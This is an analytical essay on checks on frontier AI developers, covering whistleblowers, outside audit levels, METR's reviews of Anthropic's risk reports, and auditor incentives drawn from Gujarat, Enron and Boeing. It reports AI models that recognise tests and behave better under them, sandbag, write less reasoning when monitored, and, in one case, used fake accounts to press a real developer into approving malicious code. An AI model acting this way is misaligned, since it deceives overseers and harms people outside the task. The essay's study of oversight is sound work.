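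According to Schuett, the frameworks of all three companies once included a promise to pause if their safeguards were too weak for a model's abilities. He pointed out that a pause would be extremely costly, which gives the people who judge the safeguards a strong reason to find them adequate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. As Mowshowitz reads its October filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. In the filing, Anthropic also describes AI that improves AI as central to its business, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

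There is a reasonable case for dropping the promise to pause. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies. But the promise matters most when competitors are racing ahead, and a company that drops it then shows that it was never much of a constraint. Anthropic's 2023 framework required the board to approve any update, which added a second check on changes, but the board faces the same competitive pressure as the rest of the company. Dropping the promise openly was still better than keeping it on paper and ignoring it, which would have been developer concealment.

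On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cite the February decision. More than a thousand people had signed by 24 November. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, they included safety researchers, people who want AI to develop faster, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

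The signatures are evidence of distrust, but not much evidence about whether Anthropic's controls work, because most of the signers have no way to check. Calling one company unsafe also doesn't show that its rivals are safer. The statement could still affect Anthropic's incentives, because it appeared just as the company was preparing to sell shares.

### Employees who object

If managers ignore a company's rules, employees may be the only people who know. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the technical staff who work with a model will see a new danger first, so they need a fast way to warn the people in charge. She was writing about a possible US government project to build AI that matches humans at everything, but her reasoning also fits a company. Her example is CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a warning took to reach the White House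 from nine and a half hours to less than one.

She also wants a channel for dissent that must resolve disputes as well as record them. An anonymous employee would have a representative to argue the case. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and a board of experts with legal powers would approve or reject the training of new models. A company could adopt most of this now, but its board would not have legal powers from Congress, and its executives could abolish the channel.

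On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates models for dangerous abilities. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

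Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. Developers have secrets worth protecting, including details that would help someone steal a model. But if staff don't know which conversations could get them fired, the cautious ones will say less to evaluators, whichever side is right. A company could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance what its researchers may share, and by letting someone outside management decide disputed cases.

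Schuett suggests that internal audit could act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Its staff don't report to the managers an employee might accuse, and they can take complaints to the board. Because they work inside the company, an employee can show them secret material without leaking it. This would work poorly if management had undue influence over the auditors, or if the complaint was about the board.

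An employee who goes outside the company needs legal protection. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement only after Vox exposed it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects safety staff at frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a similar standard in federal law is too strict. She would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out makes a catastrophe less likely.

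The engineer can't show that the model is dangerous, because nobody ran the test needed to find out. The California law may still protect her, because it also covers reports that a large developer has violated the law itself, which requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. She has less protection if the rule about repeating the test appears only in an internal manual.

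### What insiders see first

Employees are likely to see developer concealment before anyone else, because one of them has to falsify a form or leave out a result. They are also well placed to spot an abuse of command. An executive who wanted a model without safeguards for his own use would probably need engineers to make it. Gomez and colleagues note that external checks mostly don't cover how companies use their models before release, so employees might be the only witnesses.

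A developer's staff are less likely to notice an error they all share. People who work on the same model tend to trust the same tests, and a whistleblower can't report a risk that nobody at the company has thought of. Staff have a better chance of catching a deceptive model, because researchers with the training records and test logs are best placed to see that it behaves differently under test. But if the model fools those researchers, the risk team, the auditors and the board will probably all receive the same reassuring result.

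Seeing a failure early helps little if the person who sees it can't prevent it, as the Challenger engineers found. In the invented case, the engineer knows about the skipped test two weeks before the launch, but the directors, who could stop the launch, know only what is on the form.

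## What can an outside auditor catch?

An outside auditor can check whether a company did what its forms say it did. In the invented case of the skipped biological test, she could check the records and tell the directors, and her career wouldn't depend on anyone at the company. Whether she can do this depends on what the company lets her see and how much time she has.

An external audit examines whether a developer's safety claims are true and whether its controls work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should not only test models but examine the whole company, including its security, its computing hardware, the models it uses only internally and how it decides what to release. Some of the contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they stand to gain from demand for them, but their reasons are easy to check.

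A test can correctly find that a public chatbot refuses to help with weapons and still give a false picture of the danger. The company's own staff may be using a more capable model with fewer restrictions. A thief who copies the chatbot's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the company's filters. An engineer may loosen one of those filters the week after the test. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor treats one part of the company as if it were the whole.

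Outside checks rarely cover the models that companies use internally, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an early exception. METR assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their best internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and other non-public information.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same verdict from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference, with higher levels for audits that have more access and are more rigorous. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

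| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Outputs of several versions of a model, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that only skilled probing brings out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
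| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff in several departments | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked results; rules that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models inside and out, and any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
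| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Tricks that no expert has thought of |

Whether auditors would catch the skipped test depends on the level of the audit. Auditors at AAL-1 could run their own biological tests on the released model. They would probably notice if the retraining had made it obviously dangerous, but they would take the company's word for how it approved the launch. At AAL-2 they would repeat some of the company's tests and compare its launch records with what staff told them, so they would discover the skipped test if this launch was in their sample. Auditors at AAL-3 would follow major launch decisions as they happened and could object before customers had the model.

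AAL-4 is designed to catch a company that actively cheats. If the research lead had forged a test record, an auditor would see from tamper-evident logs that no test ever ran on that version. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, defined as models no more than a year behind the best. They say companies closest to the front should aim for AAL-2 soon. That group could be defined as companies that, in the past year, have produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

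Audits at the recommended levels are therefore much better at catching carelessness than lies. An AAL-1 auditor would probably have accepted Cruise's crash report, because auditors at that level take most company statements at face value. AAL-2 would make lying riskier, since a false statement might fall within the sample, but a well-planned deception could still succeed.

### Why outputs are not enough

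An auditor who has access only to a model's outputs is much like a customer, who types a request and reads the answer. If she asks how to make a toxin and gets no answer, she can't tell whether the model lacks the information, was trained to refuse, or would have answered if a filter hadn't blocked the reply. The difference matters because a user may get around a filter. So even at AAL-1, auditors can switch off some filters, and at higher levels they can remove all the safeguards and see the worst the model can do.

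A model can also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it hides its skill at hacking, its answers will look like those of a model without that skill. An auditor with access to the model's internals can retrain it a little to see whether the skill suddenly appears, or look at its internal activity for signs that it is holding back. She can also check that customers get the same model she tested.

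Other questions can't be answered from an AI's outputs, such as how much of the work of OpenAI's internal agents passes through its monitoring system, and whether an agent could turn that system off. Rein and Kaufman (2026) investigated both in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Rein works for METR and Kaufman for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent three weeks in July and August 2026 examining OpenAI's code, its internal documents and the instructions for its monitors, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

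This exercise was as short as an AAL-1 audit, but the auditors' access was closer to AAL-2 or even AAL-3, at least for the one system it covered. Depth of access seems to have mattered more than time, which is encouraging for auditors who have to work quickly.

Interviews are useful because documents describe what should happen, which may differ from what does. Staff can explain who wrote a document, under what pressure, and whether anyone follows it. The engineer who knew about the skipped test might tell an auditor about it if she were asked the right question and didn't fear for her job.

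Outside auditors pose the same risk of leaks as internal ones, and Brundage and colleagues suggest similar precautions, such as monitored devices. The auditor also needs to keep her tests private, because a developer that can watch them can train its next model to pass them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might pursue aims nobody gave it and do great harm. The argument rests on eight claims. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Anthropic also claims that monitoring and other safeguards would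 probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the internal version of the report, which contains material that the public version leaves out. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight". It doesn't reach AAL-1 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues because it involved no testing of the models.

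Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They reached this view mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. A good safeguard might still work on next year's model, but reassurance based on limited abilities lasts only until a new model gains those abilities.

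An auditor can also show that a model lacks an ability more easily than she can show that it has good intentions. If the model fails a hard task even with all the help she can give it, she has learned that it can't do the task, unless it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Good behavior is harder to interpret, because the model may be trustworthy or may be waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

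Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. That uncertainty makes the report much less reassuring. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that the methods never raise a false alarm. If they detect nine dangerous models in ten, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. If they detect three in ten, it lowers the chance only to about 7%.

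The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public report would have been too optimistic and could not have known it. This is good evidence that even modest extra access can change an auditor's conclusion.

But the reviewers could see only the weaknesses that Anthropic had written down, so they could not have found a problem that its staff had overlooked or kept out of the internal report. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, none of which affected a conclusion.

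METR had much better access for its next assessment, which concerned how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. A second opinion is useful here because a company has an interest in deciding that it hasn't crossed its own threshold.

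Readers can't fully check that opinion, though, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

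METR had little access in October and could publish its whole review. In November it had far more access but couldn't show most of the evidence that mattered. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants auditors to publish as much of their evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that outsiders must trust auditors not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust auditors' judgement on hard scientific questions. If auditors publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell how strict they were.

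Brundage and colleagues reply in effect that some evidence must stay secret because it would help criminals or competitors, and that much of it needs an expert to interpret it. Both positions are reasonable, but Cotra's position matters more where experts disagree about what the evidence means, as METR says they did here. An auditor who can't publish the evidence can at least list what is missing, as METR did, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

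### False claims and controls that do not run

Audits work best when a company has made a definite claim and the auditor can compare it with a record. For example, an auditor can check whether a developer tested the final version of a model, or whether a monitoring system covers all of the company's agents. To answer these questions, an auditor needs access and patience more than a theory of how AI systems think.

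An outside auditor can also check whether a company's argument supports its conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Anthropic's claim may well have been true, but a developer that has to fix a weak argument in public has a reason to write a better one next time.

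Preparing for an outside audit can itself reveal mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told that they had no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

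Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged and found no other incident as serious. The original omission was an isolated error of the kind that a second check tends to catch. The company did that check itself, but it might not have if nobody outside had been waiting for the files.

Many claims about AI safety are much harder to audit. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. She would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about the danger and looking for evidence.

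Her criticism applies less to the rest of an audit, because an auditor doesn't need a theory of AI motives to find out whether a company ran a test or who can copy its models. But her criticism explains why METR's October review ended in a best guess. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its safety procedure without knowing whether the procedure would stop a dangerous model.

Outside auditors may also share the industry's blind spots. At AAL-1, they look for dangerous abilities with much the same standard tests as developers. If those tests don't cover some new danger, the company and its auditor will both miss it. Even at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors could miss weaknesses in the whole industry's methods. An auditor who has seen inside several companies has some advantage, because she can notice when one of them worries about a danger the others have never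 tested for.

### When the model suspects a test

Every test relies on the model behaving in roughly the same way when nobody is testing it. This can fail if the model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model may then behave better than it otherwise would, just as drivers slow down near a police car.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its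 thoughts.

The 96% figure makes good results much harder to interpret, though it doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in nearly every test. A model might consider the possibility of a test without believing it, or believe it and carry on as usual. Suppose a model passes all 3,000 of an auditor's tests. If the tests resemble real use, she can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in every 1,000 uses. Now suppose that the model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. Only 120 of her results are evidence of how it behaves otherwise, and they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.5%. At a million uses a day, that would allow 25,000 failures a day instead of 1,000.

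Even this may be too generous, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic has tried to measure this unwritten awareness. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and an AI judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did.

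Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier Anthropic models. AISI's 96% and Anthropic's 43% come from tests that measure different things, so they don't conflict. The 43% is arguably more worrying, since it includes only cases in which the suspicion seems to have made a difference.

Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects how confident it can be in the model's safety, and it encourages its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. The August risk report had already listed as a limitation that this awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed. But cheema objects that the company says little about how, or how much, awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without that information, an auditor knows that her results may be misleading but can't correct them. She could try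 running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, or use access to the model's internals to suppress its evaluation awareness and see whether it behaves worse.

Suspecting that a situation isn't real can also lead a model to behave badly. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer, who had nothing to do with the test, to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

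Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model may only be playing along with a game. If a model suspects a test, its bad behaviour is therefore much stronger evidence than its good behaviour. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. An auditor at AAL-1 has little chance of settling this if two organisations with good access can't.

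Auditors have also relied on the reasoning that models write out as they work through a problem, but this record is becoming less complete. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching.

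AISI still considers it useful to monitor a model's written reasoning, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. A model can't yet plan a long, complicated fraud without writing some of it down. But as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning, auditors will learn less from reading it.

### Keeping an audit up to date

An accurate audit can be out of date a week after it ends, even if the model is the same, because the company may have given the model a new tool, changed its instructions or loosened a filter. Rein and Kaufman's exercise covered OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, and left out changes that OpenAI was already making. Companies also release major models so often that an audit at AAL-2 could easily finish just as a new model replaces the one it covered.

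Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company as often as that part changes. They would review slow-changing parts, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor settings that can change overnight. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when any of them stopped being true. Under this rule, retraining the model in the invented case would have automatically cancelled the earlier biological result, regardless of what the research lead wrote on the form.

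Auditors can also work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Evaluators who are in the building when staff retrain a model are much more likely to hear about a skipped test before the launch. They may also become friendly with the people they are checking, a risk that depends partly on who selects and pays them.

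Higher assurance levels also call for compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its chips. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so if a large amount is unaccounted for, the company may have trained a model in secret. This could expose developer concealment and some abuses of command, such as an executive's private copy of a model with its safeguards removed. But a small copy would need little computing power, and Brundage and colleagues expect only AAL-4 to detect it reliably.

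These methods work well against changes made after an audit and against dishonest companies. They help less with a dishonest model, because a model that recognises tests can behave well no matter how many automated tests auditors run. Auditors would make more progress by reading the model's internal activity, which they would do to some extent at AAL-2 and thoroughly at AAL-3. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 shows that tools for reading this activity can already detect something that the model's answers don't reveal, but they can't yet show that a model is safe.

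Models seem to be changing faster than the methods for auditing them. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that auditing, monitoring and investigating AI systems could all become harder. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves. Auditors can't do much about this alone, since developers decide how to train a model and whether to keep its reasoning readable.

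Auditors also lack the authority to make a developer delay a release. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it. METR's reviews have still had some effect, exposing weak arguments and giving outsiders a more sober view of Anthropic's monitoring. But when METR thought Anthropic's case was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, it could only publish that opinion, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 the following month.

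## What makes auditors report what they find?

An auditor who discovers a problem still has to decide whether to report it. The company being audited usually chooses the auditor, pays her fee and decides whether to hire her again, so she may lose the client if she reports honestly. This can make even a highly skilled auditor with full access a poor check on the company.

### The price of silence

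*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models this problem with an owner, an agent who works for him, and a supervisor who watches the agent. The owner sees what the agent produces but can't tell whether a poor result comes from a hard job or from laziness. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job was easy, which she can hide but can't forge. If she shows it to the owner, the agent loses the extra pay for supposedly difficult work, so he will offer her up to that amount to keep quiet. The offer might be cash, a favour or a later job.

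The owner therefore has to make reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as her silence is worth to the agent. He can reward her for reports, reduce what the agent stands to lose, or make side deals harder. Tirole argues that such deals can considerably reduce how hard supervisors look and how much they report. In the model, the supervisor hides only findings that would hurt the agent, so a critical report from an auditor paid by the company is much stronger evidence than a favourable one.

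With AI, the public is in the owner's position, the developer is the agent and the auditor is the supervisor. If the auditor cares only about money, she will report a problem when

q × F > V

V is what the auditor gains by staying silent, q is the chance that someone later exposes her silence, and F is what she would then lose. If keeping the client is worth $5 million and the chance of exposure is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $50 million for her to be better off reporting. A small audit firm may not have that much to lose. If bankruptcy would cost its owners only $10 million, a larger fine makes no difference to them, so the chance of exposure has to exceed 50%.

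Most auditors also care about doing honest work. But a system that fails this test relies on their honesty, and institutional checks are supposed to make that unnecessary. The $5 million may be too low. If a finding would delay a product worth hundreds of millions, the developer can afford to offer the auditor much more than repeat business, such as a large consulting contract.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

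The best evidence that auditors' incentives can be fixed comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, plants paid about $480 on average for a report, and some paid as little as $200. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors presumably never took the measurements.

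Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have these audits. For about half of them, picked at random, the researchers changed four things:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
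- Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool instead of from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 an audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other plants kept the old system, but near the end of the experiment engineers repeated readings at a sample of them too. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their boiler chimneys. The repeat readings showed that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants just below the limit, where a reading satisfies the regulator without looking suspiciously good, but the engineers found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely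 showed that a plant was within the limit.

Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

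Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by better people taking the better-paid work. The best-paid auditors also earned only $350 more per audit than the worst-paid. In the formula, random assignment and pooled pay lowered V, because a plant could no longer hire or dismiss its auditor. The repeat readings raised q, and the accuracy bonus raised F.

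Each plant got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when somebody re-checks the readings. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. A plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checks her work.

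### Why AI audits are harder to re-check

In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney ten days later, using the same method. The limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and everyone agreed on what that meant. AI safety has no agreed unit of measurement like this. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, points out that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that experts agree on little about the key risks.

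If two honest auditors can reach different conclusions about the same model, a difference between their reports is poor evidence that either cheated. An accuracy bonus would then reward the first auditor for guessing what the second will say. Both would do best by using the same standard tests, which would make them more likely to share errors.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms, so the researchers could see which auditors were consistently too lenient. Only a few companies train frontier models. An auditor with two clients doesn't produce enough reports to reveal a pattern, and she may hope that one of them will hire her, even if she was assigned to them at random.

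Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. A model that detects a test could similarly behave well only while it is being tested. Changing how auditors are paid can't make them report problems that are hidden from them in this way.

Random re-checks by a second auditor could still expose an auditor who had been captured by the developer, as long as she had misreported facts that leave a record, such as whether the developer tested the final version of a model. They would be much less useful for judging her opinion that a model is safe. An audit of moderate depth costs $1 million or more, so repeating a fifth of it might add $200,000, which is very little for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI.

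### Enron, Boeing and New York's employers

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that hid large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. But Andersen had far more than that to lose, since its worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion a year. Ten years of Enron's fees at the 2000 rate would have come to less than 6% of one year's revenue, so even a small chance of ruin should have persuaded the firm to speak up.

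The people at Andersen who dealt with Enron had different incentives from the firm as a whole. The career of the partner in charge of the account depended on that one client. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own accounting experts, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Penalizing a firm may therefore do little to deter the partner who signs the report.

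Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI models* presents the collapse as a sign of how much auditors risk with each signature. The collapse also suggests that this risk doesn't always keep auditors honest.

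Congress responded by creating a board to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricting the other services they can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted a rule making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt one. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in force anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. They also cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

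Checkers who work for the company they check may not report the problems they find, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers' staff do certification work on its behalf, and Boeing employees did much of this work for the MAX. Two MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. A House of Representatives committee later found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to tell it about possible safety problems. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

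These employees had better access and more relevant skill than almost any outsider, and they could withhold approval, but they depended on Boeing for pay and promotion. The arrangement doesn't always fail, since American airlines had an excellent safety record for years while relying on it. The FAA had good reason to delegate because it couldn't hire enough experts of its own, and an AI regulator would be under the same pressure to rely on developers' staff. Since the crashes, Congress has given the FAA more say over which employees may act for it.

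Two Boeing pilots also deceived the FAA about the software, as the company admitted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department. This was concealment by the developer, so better incentives for checkers to report would have helped only if one of them had known about it.

New York City's law on hiring software failed at an earlier stage, because few employers seem to have published an audit. Since July 2023, employers there may use certain automated tools in hiring and promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for racial and sex bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues reported in 2024 that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit results from only 18.

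Nobody knows how many of the other 373 broke the law. The law covers only software that largely replaces or outweighs human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, uses no such tool or has decided that its tool isn't covered. The city also had trouble identifying violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while his own auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

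The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites this law as apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It warns that a badly designed audit system could also miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than the public. Gujarat had a milder form of New York's problem, in that about 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no audit in a given year. The reforms made no clear difference to that share.

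### Who chooses, pays and punishes

The main American proposal for AI audits is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. A developer with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the government, to report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

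An earlier discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would use similar licensed auditors but combine the two jobs. It would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and its audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed going further with what they call regulatory markets. The government would set the results it wants and license private regulators, which would write and enforce detailed rules for achieving them. The regulators would compete to sell this service to developers.

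Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may permit AI industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who licenses the auditor | Main penalty for a bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | State regulator | Lower pay; possible loss of certificate |
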